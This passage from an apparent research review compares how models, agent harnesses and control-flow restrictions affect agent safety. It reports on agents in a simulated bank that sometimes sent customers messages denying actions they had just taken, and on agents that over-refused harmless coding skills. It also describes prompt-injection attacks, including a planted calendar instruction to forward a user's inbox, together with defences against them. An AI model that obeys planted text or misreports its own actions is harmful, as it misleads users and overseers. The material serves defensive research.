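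The more capable model is therefore harder to misuse but can do more damage when misuse succeeds. As a rough calculation, if the jailbreak results applied to every hacking request, 41% of requests would get past Sol and 8.5% past GPT-6 Astra. Multiplying these by the success rates on Irregular's hard challenges gives the share of requests that would end in a successful hack, about 7% for Sol and 3% for Astra, so Sol would be the more dangerous model. On the AI Security Institute's network, the same calculation gives 0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, so Astra would be more dangerous.

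The calculation combines separate tests, assumes one request per attacker and leaves out the monitoring that OpenAI adds around its models. Allowing more requests would mostly help the attacker using Astra, because someone who keeps rewording a request may eventually get past a refusal, as the competitions showed, but rewording won't give Sol the skill to break into a network where it failed every attempt.

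## Experiments that vary model and harness together

Hagag and colleagues' browser tests were a crossed experiment because every model ran in every structure. The structures differed mainly in how agents divided the work, whereas most crossed experiments compare complete harnesses, with some measuring safety and others task success.

### How a crossed experiment divides the variance

Wang and colleagues, in their study of medical agents, write the score of model m in harness h on run r as a sum of five parts:

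yₘₕᵣ = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + εₘₕᵣ

The average of all the scores is μ. The model effect α is a model's average score minus μ, and the harness effect β is a harness's average score minus μ. The interaction γ is what remains of the average score for a model-harness pair after subtracting μ, α and β. The remainder ε is a single run's score minus the average for its pair.

To turn these into shares of the variance, square each effect and add up the squares over all the runs. With M models, H harnesses and R runs of each pair, the sums are:

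- model: H × R × Σα²
- harness: M × R × Σβ²
- interaction: R × Σγ²
- remainder: Σε²

If every pair has the same number of runs, the four sums add up exactly to the total variation. Here is an example with invented unsafe-action rates, two models, three harnesses and two runs of each pair:

| | Pipeline | Loop | Loop with reviewer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 11%, 13% | 14%, 18% | 13%, 15% | 14% |
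| Model B | 18%, 22% | 33%, 39% | 21%, 23% | 26% |
| Average | 16% | 26% | 18% | 20% |

One model averages 6 points below the overall average of 20%, and the other averages 6 points above it. Each model has six runs, so the sum of squares for the model is 6 × (6² + 6²) = 432. The three harnesses differ from the overall average by −4, +6 and −2 points and have four runs each, so the sum of squares for the harness is 4 × (4² + 6² + 2²) = 224.

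Model A's effect is −6 and the loop's is +6, so without an interaction Model A in the loop would average 20%. It actually averages 16%, so the interaction, γ, is −4. The other five pairs have interactions of 2 or 4 points in either direction, and the squared interactions sum to 96 across all runs. Differences between repeated runs add another 40. The total sum of squares is 792, of which the model accounts for 55%, the harness 28%, the interaction 12% and differences between repeated runs 5%.

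These percentages also depend on whether the scores are averages or individual test results. Suppose each run consisted of 100 tests and an analyst used the 1,200 individual results, safe or unsafe, instead of the 12 averages. The total variation would then include differences between individual tests, so the model would account for 2.3% of it, the harness for 1.2% and the interaction for 0.5%, with 96% left over. The model's share would still be nearly twice the harness's, but both would look negligible. Shares from studies that use different kinds of scores are therefore not comparable, although the ratio between two shares within one study is still informative.

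### Six models in four harnesses

Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks in four configurations and scored 60,112 answers. The harness's 0.5% share is so small partly because Gringras calculated it from individual answers. Gringras registered the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data, but later added one of the models and replaced a benchmark that turned out not to test safety.

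In the simplest configuration, the program sends the question to the model once. The second uses the common ReAct loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools, here for up to five rounds. In the third, a second call to the same model criticises the answer, and the model may then revise it once. In the fourth, map-reduce, the model splits the question into smaller ones, answers each in a separate call and combines the answers.

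The benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance, the model 1.5%, the harness 0.5% and the interaction between model and harness another 0.5%. The benchmark's share mostly reflects differences in how the tests are built. With a direct call, models gave the safe answer 90.8% of the time on a test of social bias, but 33.8% of the time on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user has expressed.

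Averaged over the benchmarks, the results for each model were:

| Model | Safe answers, direct call | Change with loop | Change with critic | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
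| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

Gemini's figures cover only three benchmarks, because an older Gemini model had answered the sycophancy questions. In the table's averages for the other five models, the model accounts for 53% of the variance, the harness for 29%, and interaction and chance for the remaining 18%.

Without the map-reduce column, though, the harness's share falls from 29% to about 0.5%. Across all six models, the loop and the critic each lowered safety by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin Gringras had set in advance for treating results as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1).

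#### Why map-reduce lowered the scores

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. A question about social bias might offer "Robert", "Margaret" and "Not answerable", where the last is correct if the passage doesn't say. A call that receives only part of the question, without the options, might answer with a name. The call that combines the answers receives the full question, but it works from the earlier calls' output.

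Gringras tested this explanation on 200 questions about bias and common misconceptions by restoring the options in every call. This recovered 91% of the lost safety for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4. Losing the options therefore explains much of the drop in safety for four of the five models. A smaller comparison, on 50 bias questions with DeepSeek, supports this. Gringras's map-reduce lowered accuracy by 28 points, while a LangChain version in which every call also included the original question lowered it by 4.

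Such a drop probably doesn't mean the model has become less safe. When Gringras asked matched questions without options, safety scores were about 5 points higher on bias and 20 points higher on sycophancy, although the scoring method also changed. Map-reduce seems to have changed the test as well as the model's behaviour.

The average also hides large changes in individual cells. DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA, the misconceptions benchmark, rose 9.7 points with the critic and fell 37.8 with map-reduce, which accounts for the 47.5-point range. On sycophancy, map-reduce lowered Opus's score from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average change across models was only 0.4 points, so it would have been a misleading guide to deploying either one.

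Map-reduce raised scores on the refusal benchmark by about 8 points, but not all the changes were improvements. GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless requests (37.1%, down from 57.1%), but Llama 4 refused fewer unsafe ones (83.2%, down from 94.4%).

#### Why this is only a partial test of position

In practice, the ReAct loop gave the model only slightly more control than a direct call, though it sits much higher on the five-step ladder. The model's only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of its own prompt, so it couldn't delete a file or send an email. It called a tool in only 24% of the loop records, and in the rest the loop ended after one round.

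The benchmarks also measured bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, all of which concern what a model says. Gringras did not test hacking, deception or other behaviour with more serious consequences. The small effect of the loop is good evidence that a loop alone doesn't make a model's answers more biased or less truthful, but it is little help in predicting what an agent would do with access to a bank account.

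In a follow-up experiment, Gringras built three chains of four model calls each, which differed only in how insistently they told the model to check for bias. The mildest chain changed accuracy on the bias benchmark by less than 4 points for every model. The most insistent lowered it by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral), mainly because models began to answer "cannot be determined" when the passage contained the answer. In a study that compared only a direct call with the insistent chain, an effect of the prompt could easily be mistaken for an effect of the extra calls. But extra calls can also have some effect of their own, since even the mildest chain raised Llama 4's score on TruthfulQA by 10 points.

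### A simulated bank

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents can take harmful actions. Four open-weight models ran in five harnesses as customer-service agents for a simulated bank, with 156 cases for each of the 20 combinations. The agents could take actions such as refunding fees, transferring money and cancelling loans, under rules adapted from EU law. For example, a customer might ask to cancel a credit agreement 15 days after signing it, when the limit is 14 days. If the agent refused, the customer pressed for an exception.

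The simulation did not block forbidden actions. Huyut scored each case from the agent's actions and messages, and counted it as correct if the agent did everything the rules required and nothing they forbade.

| Model | Pipeline | Loop | Loop, policy by search | Loop, long memory | Loop with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
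| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| All models | 90.5% | 88.8% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 92.1% |

The pipeline and the plain loop allow an unusually clean comparison of control-flow position because both harnesses have the same tools and rulebook, and neither involves human approval. In the pipeline, the bank's software looks up everything relevant, and the model returns a list of actions to carry out. In the loop, the model picks one tool at a time, sees the result and decides what to do next, for up to 20 steps.

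The loop was correct 1.7 percentage points less often, which could be due to chance. Huyut had expected it to break rules about the order of steps, such as checking a customer's identity before revealing a balance. Neither harness produced any violations in the cases that tested such rules. Giving the model control of the sequence seems to have added little risk for these models and this kind of work.

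Other changes to the harness had clearer effects. The reviewer, a second call to the same model that could block an action or message, cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4% without making the agent refuse more legitimate requests. A long record of harmless customer history raised violations slightly, to 11.1%. When the agent had to search for the rules, it broke them in 17.1% of the cases where the search missed the relevant section, compared with 10.3% where the search found it.

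The harness also changed which model looked safest. Qwen ranked first with the reviewer and last when it had to search for the rules. A calculation from the table attributes 33% of the variance to the harness and 25% to the model, leaving 42% for interaction and chance. In Gringras's results, the model accounted for more of the variance than the harness.

That order may not hold elsewhere. The four models are similar in quality, and two are versions of the same model, so switching between them was unlikely to change the results much. Each rate in the table also has a margin of error of about five points. Huyut's test for an interaction fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), so the changes in ranking are better treated as a reason to test in more than one harness than as a reliable ordering.

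Some failures came from the models' limited ability, and no harness fixed them. The agents got 67% to 71% of the loan-cancellation cases right whichever harness they used, largely because they miscounted days. The reviewer didn't help with these cases, presumably because it made the same mistake, but it raised the share of disputed-payment cases handled correctly from 69% to 88%.

In 26% of the violations Huyut found, the agent sent the customer a message denying the action it had just taken. Scoring only the conversation would have counted those cases as correct refusals.

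### Risky skills in coding agents

Coding agents can load skills, which are packages of instructions and code that other people have published. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSkillRisk*, collected 263 risky skills from public marketplaces and paired each with a harmless request from a user. An agent might follow a useful-looking skill and send private data to a stranger along the way. The study covers 13 models and three commercial harnesses. These are the shares of tasks in which the agent took an unsafe action:

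| Model | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 39.2% | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 23.6% | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.4% | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | | 20.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | | 17.9% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 17.1% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | | 52.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | | | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | | | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 33.5% | 30.0% | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | | 32.3% | |
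| GLM 5.1 | 18.6% | 20.9% | |
| Kimi K2.6 | | 30.4% | |

The blank cells are a serious limitation, because only DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5.1 ran in more than one harness. Gemini CLI has the highest rate whether one compares the harnesses' weakest, middle or strongest models, but it ran only Gemini models, so either the harness or the models could be responsible.

For DeepSeek and GLM, the model mattered much more than the harness. Moving from Codex to Claude Code lowered DeepSeek's rate by nine tasks out of 263 and raised GLM's by six. Replacing DeepSeek with GLM lowered the rate by 15 points in Codex and 9 in Claude Code. Across these four combinations, the model accounts for 94% of the variance and the harness for 0.2%.

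This result is weak evidence against position as a predictor of risk, because the two harnesses put the model in almost the same position. Both are coding agents in which the model can write and run commands, so both are near the top of the ladder. The result suggests only that choosing between two similar products made little difference for these models.

There is some evidence here that capability predicts risk. In each of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families, newer or larger models generally took fewer unsafe actions. DeepSeek is an exception, since V4 Pro did slightly worse than V3.2 in the same harness.

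Liu and colleagues argue that the harness determines whether an agent can stop a risky job. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 warned the user and abandoned the task in 38% of cases, while agents in Codex and Gemini CLI almost never did. But GLM abandoned only 6% of tasks in Claude Code, and DeepSeek V3.2 abandoned 2%. Much of the difference between harnesses therefore seems to come from the Claude models.

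Instructions had a bigger effect than the change of harness did. Liu and colleagues wrote a skill that warns about common risks and loaded it before the risky one. This cut the unsafe-action rate by 11 to 21 points in the four systems they tested, without changing what the model controlled. It also made the agents overcautious about 22.5% of harmless skills.

An older study, SafeAgentBench (2024), may conflict with the newer ones. It tested agents on 750 tasks in physical settings, and Gringras cites it as finding that the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model. Gringras gives no figures for either effect, so the claim can't be compared with the variance shares in the newer studies.

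### How the harness changes capability

Claude Opus 4.5's scores on SWE-Bench Mobile already showed that capability depends partly on the harness. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of general research questions that require tools. The first harness was a ReAct loop. The second had a planner, an actor that used the tools, and a rater that could send the work back. In the third, the model wrote a plan once and then carried it out.

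The results on the harder questions, counting only completed runs, were:

| Model | ReAct loop | Planner, actor and rater | Plan once, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5% | 52.9% | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 75.5% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.0% | 84.9% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

A calculation from these figures attributes 72% of the variance to the model, 14% to the harness, and the remaining 14% to model-harness interaction and chance. Opus's accuracy differed by about 28 points between harnesses. A fault in Anthropic's service cut many Claude runs short, however, and counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points.

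The ReAct loop had different tools from the other two harnesses, which may explain part of its deficit. The other two had identical tools, but the models still ranked differently in them. Opus beat Gemini by 10 points in the harness with the rater and lost by 4 in the one where the model planned only once.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness. The prediction held for the Claude family on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, with faulty runs excluded. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model depended on its harness at least as much as the weakest.

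This makes it harder to attribute harm to position or capability. Suppose a company moves Opus from the ReAct loop to the harness with a rater, and the new system is better at breaking into networks. In a crossed experiment, the whole increase would count as an effect of the harness. But part of it could come from the system's greater skill, which a capability test run in the new harness would have detected. The reverse can also happen, as it did with DrugAgent.

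#### How much the choice of models matters

Wang and colleagues found a similar division on medical tasks. They ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 tasks, three times each. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. The harness's share ranged from 5% on clinical calculations to 25% on finding facts in long patient histories.

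Wang and colleagues also calculated the ratio of how much scores vary when only the harness changes to how much they vary when only the model changes. On the patient histories, the ratio was 0.64 with all five models, so the model mattered more, but it was 1.45 with only three of the five, so the harness mattered more. They cite another group's ratio of 7.8 on coding tasks with three frontier models.

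Much of the harness's effect on scores came from whether the agent answered at all. On the two kinds of task where Wang and colleagues could check this, the share of runs with an answer differed by as much as 54 points between harnesses. On questions that agents answered in every harness, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. A low score in one harness may therefore mean that the agent ran out of time or never submitted an answer.

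In Wang and colleagues' minimal harness, removing the planning tool and the displayed plan lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success on browser tasks from 18% to about zero but did not change Qwen3.6-35B's. Removing the summaries of earlier work lowered Qwen's success on the same tasks from 44% to about 5%, mostly because the accumulated history no longer fitted in the model's input.

#### Taking the decision to stop away from the model

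Harnesses can also raise capability by giving the model less control. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) is a harness for small models that run on a laptop. Such models often report that they have finished when the file they were supposed to write doesn't exist. Mingbird checks the folder and rejects the claim if the check fails, so the model can no longer decide on its own when to stop.

A model with about two billion parameters scored 0.82 out of 1 in the Mingbird harness and 0.27 in the best of three competing harnesses. Wang and Huang were testing their own product, so this gap may overstate Mingbird's advantage. Their comparison of Mingbird with and without most of its completion checks is more convincing because everything else stayed the same. Those checks raised the average score by 0.15 on 18 tasks that were not used in its design, and putting the same instruction in the prompt did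 not match that gain.

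## Designs that restrict what the model controls or can reach

Mingbird took away the model's control over when to stop in order to make it more useful, whereas security researchers restrict what models decide so that agents are safer. The researchers' designs also test what causes harm. If an agent does less harm once the model no longer controls which steps run, and this holds for weak and strong models alike, then the model's position in the control flow affects risk independently of its capability. Most of these designs defend against prompt injection.

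### Fixing the plan before the model reads anything

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) gives six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model lists its tool calls before it sees any outside data, and the software then runs only those calls.

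In their example, a user asks an email assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. Suppose a stranger has sent the user a calendar invitation containing an instruction to forward the user's inbox.

| Stage | Ordinary loop | Fixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | The model chooses to read the calendar | The model lists two calls: read today's calendar, then email John Doe |
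| After reading | The model chooses its next step with the stranger's text in its context | The list is already closed |
| Next action | It may email John Doe, or search the inbox and email the stranger | The software emails John Doe |
| Worst result of the planted text | Anything the assistant's tools allow | A false or altered message to John Doe |

The fixed plan protects the choice of steps and, in this case, the recipient, but not the wording of the email. Other patterns isolate the untrusted text further. In map-reduce, a separate model reads each document and may return only a simple answer, such as yes or no, so a malicious document can at worst be misclassified.

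*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea furthest, with a system called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as an email address. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains the system in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

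Willison had proposed a similar pair of models in 2023, but in his version an attacker's text could still supply the address a message was sent to. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, therefore tracks where each value came from. It sends a message to an address taken from an email only if the user's rules mark that address as trusted. Otherwise it can ask the user.

CaMeL's planner looks like a code writer on the five-step ladder, one step above an agent that calls tools in a loop. Yet CaMeL should be much harder to hijack than that agent, because it changes what the model has read by the time it decides. The ladder ranks only how much the model decides, so a useful measure of position for prompt injection would also have to include what the model has read.

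### Attack success and completed tasks

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, re-ran CaMeL and three other defences on 15 open-weight models. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks, with 929 attacks per model. They also tested their own design, CapLite. Before the agent reads any data, CapLite fixes every action that changes something. It then allows an action only if the user's request states details such as the recipient and the amount.

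| Defence | What it restricts | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 16.7% | 59.4% |
| Progent | Each call must fit a policy on permitted calls | 4.9% | 43.8% |
| IPIGuard | The agent follows a plan of tool calls made in advance | 3.1% | 40.1% |
| DRIFT | Calls must fit a planned sequence and a checklist | 1.5% | 35.7% |
| CaMeL | The agent runs a program written in advance, under data rules | 0.1% | 24.9% |
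| CapLite | Actions are fixed in advance, with key details from the request | 0% | 28.1% |

The averages hide a strong pattern by model size. These are the attack success rates for four models of the Qwen3 family, where B stands for billions of parameters:

| Model | No defence | Progent | IPIGuard | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8% | 3.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.4% | 4.0% | 5.1% | 0.2% |
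| Qwen3-8B | 19.5% | 4.3% | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.9% | 14.2% | 6.1% | 0% |

Without a defence, more than four times as many attacks succeeded against the largest model as against the smallest, presumably because the largest was better at following instructions, including planted ones. Dziemian and colleagues found a slight tendency the other way, but many of their models came from companies that train them to resist such attacks. Under CaMeL, model size stopped mattering, and the 32B model was safer than the undefended 1.7B model, which capability alone can't explain.

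Some of CaMeL's safety came from agents that couldn't be hijacked because they did nothing. With Granite-4.2-8B, CaMeL's programs failed to run in 68% of episodes. But inaction doesn't explain the result for Gemma-4-12B, where attacks succeeded 357 times without a defence and never under CaMeL. With that model, CaMeL still completed 55.5% of tasks under attack, compared with 63.4% for the undefended agent.

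The loss in completed tasks is probably smaller for frontier models, because CaMeL was designed and tested mainly with large hosted models, and 13 of the 15 models here have 12 billion parameters or fewer. CapLite's zero counts only harmful actions. It leaves out attacks that only change what the agent tells its user, which CapLite does not prevent.

Fixed plans have to be longer when the agent can't predict what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) uses fixed plans for agents that operate desktop software. Plans for AgentDojo averaged 4.9 tool calls, but the desktop plans averaged 41.1 calls and 213 lines of code in the fullest version, because the planner had to prepare for screens it had not yet seen. The quality of the planner largely determined how many tasks the system completed. A more capable model therefore makes a fixed-plan agent more useful, even if it does little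 to make the agent more secure.

A plan also gives much less protection if no software enforces it. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) compares letting four models choose each step as they went with having them first write a plan for guidance. The plan lowered the average attack success rate only from 90.55% to 79.05%, and it did not make DeepSeek-V3 any safer.

### Changing the plan safely

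Many tasks need a new plan partway through, for example when a website blocks access or a file is missing. If the planner reads an agent's explanation of the problem, planted text in that explanation can influence the next plan. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to prevent this. An agent that fails must pick its reason from a fixed list, and the planner sees only that reason. The planner can then repair the plan with seven operations, such as adding a subtask or reassigning one to another agent. The software rejects any plan that breaks the rules on which tools each agent may use and where its output may go.

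Kaer was tested on 14 tasks with unexpected obstacles, in a team where one agent was malicious. Each model went through 820 attack trials and 70 ordinary ones. Kaer was compared with Magentic-One, an undefended system whose planner reads every reply, and with ControlValve, which sets rules in advance on which agents may run and what instructions they may receive. Robustness is the share of attack trials in which the attacker failed.

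| Design | Robustness: GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tasks completed: Sol | Terra | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 92.3% | 88.0% | 79.9% | 64.3% | 65.7% | 41.4% |
| Kaer with free-text reports | 75.7% | 76.3% | 72.3% | 74.3% | 60.0% | 51.4% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% | 80.4% | 78.7% | 54.3% | 34.3% | 54.3% |
| ControlValve without instruction rules | 42.2% | 59.1% | 60.2% | 75.7% | 68.6% | 55.7% |
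| Magentic-One | 35.0% | 47.8% | 50.1% | 91.4% | 78.6% | 84.3% |

Robustness still varied by 12 points between models within Kaer, from 92.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 79.9% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. In Magentic-One it varied by 15 points, but the order was reversed and Sol was the easiest to attack. A ranking of these models from one design would have been wrong for the other.

The design accounts for 88% of the variance across all 15 robustness figures, the model for 3%, and interaction and chance for 8% (η², calculated from the table). The comparison favours a larger share for the design, because the designs range from no defence to a strict one, while two of the three models belong to the same generation.

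Most successful attacks on Kaer came through the output of finished subtasks, which other agents read and sometimes acted on within their own permissions. DeepSeek's agents acted on such output more often, which helps explain its lower score. Mallick and colleagues had a model check each finished output. In a test limited to attacks through this route, the check raised robustness from about 87% to 96.8% for both GPT models without noticeably reducing the number of tasks they completed.

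The free-text version changes only whether the planner sees the agent's own explanation of a failure. The permissions and the checks on new plans stay the same. Successful attacks rose from 63 to 199 with Sol, from 98 to 194 with Terra, and from 165 to 227 with DeepSeek. Showing the planner untrusted text therefore caused harm even with permissions unchanged. This is good evidence that the information behind a decision matters, but it isn't evidence about moving a model up or down the ladder, because the planner had the same decisions to make in both versions.

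Hiding the explanations can also prevent tasks from being completed. Some tasks depended on a detail found along the way, such as where a dataset was stored, and the fixed list couldn't convey it. The overall effect is less clear. Two models completed more tasks with free text and the third completed fewer, but gaps of 6 to 10 points could be due to chance in 70 trials.

### Whether permissions do the work

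CaMeL and Kaer limit both what an agent decides and what it can reach, so the permissions might account for most of their success. The invented refund example showed how much permissions can matter, and NVIDIA attributes most of the risk to the tools.

Two well-known tests for developers do not consider control flow. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside in one agent. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, collect the private data and send it out. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of flaw, and reports that the companies usually fixed it by blocking the agent's way to send data out. This fix removes a permission but need not change what decides the agent's steps.

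Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

As Willison (2025) notes in *New prompt injection papers*, his own test covers only data theft, while Meta's third property also covers harmful changes.

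Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that has all three properties. The developer can make it safer by letting it read only messages from trusted senders, denying it private data, or having a person approve each message to anyone outside a trusted list. The model can keep control of the loop under any of these changes. Meta's other examples include a research assistant that replans freely but has no private data, and a coding agent that runs its own programs on internal systems but reads only trusted sources.

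Meta's rule and the fixed plan treat the message to John Doe differently. The assistant reads a calendar that strangers can write to, sees private appointments and sends an email, so Meta's rule would call for supervision. A fixed plan would let the email go ahead because planted text can't change the recipient. Meta's rule is more cautious here, since the planted text could still alter the message. But Meta gives hypothetical examples rather than measurements, and says the rule doesn't cover ordinary mistakes by the agent.

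Progent is close to testing permissions alone, because the model still chooses every step and the policy only limits its calls. It cut successful attacks by 71%, compared with 81% for IPIGuard's plans. However, the agent's own model writes both the policy and the plan, so a bad result may be due to a poorly written policy or plan rather than a weakness in that type of restriction.

The nearest thing to a crossed experiment is a test in which Xu and colleagues removed one part of CapLite at a time. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 7,432, across eight models:

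| | Key details must come from the user's request | No such check |
|---|---|---|
| Actions fixed before reading | 0 | 106 |
| Model can add actions after reading | 53 | 1,258 (ordinary agent) |

At face value, either restriction alone prevents more than 90% of the attacks, and only the two together prevent all of them. The check on details, which works like a permission, mattered somewhat more than the fixed actions. It also reduced completion of ordinary tasks more. Removing it raised the share completed by 5.6 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for letting the model add actions.

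But the ordinary agent in the last cell also lacks CapLite's other parts, such as a separate stage that can only look things up. Those parts may account for much of the drop from 1,258. None of these experiments fully separates the effect of position from the effect of permissions. An experiment that did would keep the rest of the agent identical in all four cells and repeat the test with models of very different capability.

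Restricting what a model controls may not be completely separable from restricting what it can reach, because software enforces a plan by refusing every call that isn't in it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) illustrates this with computer-checked proofs. In one example, the plan is to look up the user's account number, read an email and show a summary. The agent also has a web-fetching tool that the plan never uses. A planted instruction can make the agent leak the account number if that tool stays available, but the same plan is secure if the software withdraws the tool when the agent opens the email.

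Dongol proves this for every fixed plan, provided the software withdraws every tool that planted text could trigger and never restores it. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's capability, because it holds however readily the model follows planted instructions, within limits such as one call per instruction. The proof covers leaks but not other unwanted actions. Withdrawing the tools would also stop an agent from sending a reply after reading an email, even if its task required one.

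In practice, a plan therefore differs from ordinary permissions partly in when it is made. A developer who sets permissions once has to allow for every request the assistant might receive, including emails to many different people. A planner knows the specific request, so it can allow one email to John Doe and nothing else, but it has to work out correctly what the request needs before reading anything else.

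## Incident records and usage data

The experiments on restricted agents took place in test environments, so they can't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. Incident records cover real events but mostly leave out agents that did their jobs without trouble. A kind of agent can therefore look dangerous just because many people use it, or because researchers and journalists pay it more attention.

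### Realised harm by level of autonomy

The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues released in September 2026, has 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and merged duplicates among the 602 candidates they found. In 336 of the records, a generative AI system took the action itself. In most of the others, the AI was the target of an attack or a person acted on its output.

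Kumar and colleagues labelled each event by the most independent action the system took in it, regardless of how the product was marketed. They classed Copilot as an assistant in the email flaw case because the user had started the interaction. An approval-gated system needs a person to confirm a consequential action. They classed Replit's coding agent as semi-autonomous because it was doing a job the user had given it but ran several consequential commands without approval for each one. They classed the Remoteli bot as fully autonomous because it published posts in a continuous loop without anyone checking them first.

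These labels are closer to Feng and colleagues' user roles than to the five-step ladder. If ordinary code ran the Remoteli bot's loop and the model only wrote the posts, the model was near the bottom of the ladder even though the bot had the highest autonomy label.

The table gives the number of records with realised harm, out of all the records of that kind:

| How the event became public | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
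|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack seen in the wild | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure without an attacker | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| All records | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

The share of records involving harm rises steeply with autonomy in the bottom row, but mostly not in the rows above it. Failures without an attacker nearly always caused harm, though slightly less often with fully autonomous systems (81%) than with semi-autonomous ones (94%). Disclosures and demonstrations almost never caused harm at any level. Only attacks in the wild show a clear increase, from 69% for semi-autonomous systems to 100% for fully autonomous ones. That row has just four records for the two lowest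 levels.

The share of records involving harm rises with autonomy mostly because the mix of records changes. Field events, meaning attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, make up 8% of the records for assistants, 8% for approval-gated systems, 31% for semi-autonomous systems and 56% for fully autonomous ones. Across all levels, 83% of field events caused harm, compared with 1.2% of disclosures and demonstrations. If those two rates applied at every level of autonomy, the mix alone would produce harm shares of 8%, 8%, 26% and 47%, close to the actual figures.

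Kumar and colleagues also adjusted for the mix directly. For each level of autonomy, they averaged the harm shares in the four classes, using the same weights from the full catalogue each time. The adjusted shares in the full catalogue are 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated systems, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones.

The same method works on the table above, which covers only the 336 records. Attacks in the wild are 22.6% of the full catalogue and failures without an attacker are 18.9%. Semi-autonomous systems had no realised harm in the other two classes, so their adjusted share is:

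0.226 × 24/35 + 0.189 × 16/17 ≈ 33%

The other three levels are 35%, 41% and 43%. The 41% for approval-gated systems depends on two records. If the one attack in the wild had caused no harm, the figure would fall to 19%.

#### Why the adjustment doesn't settle the question

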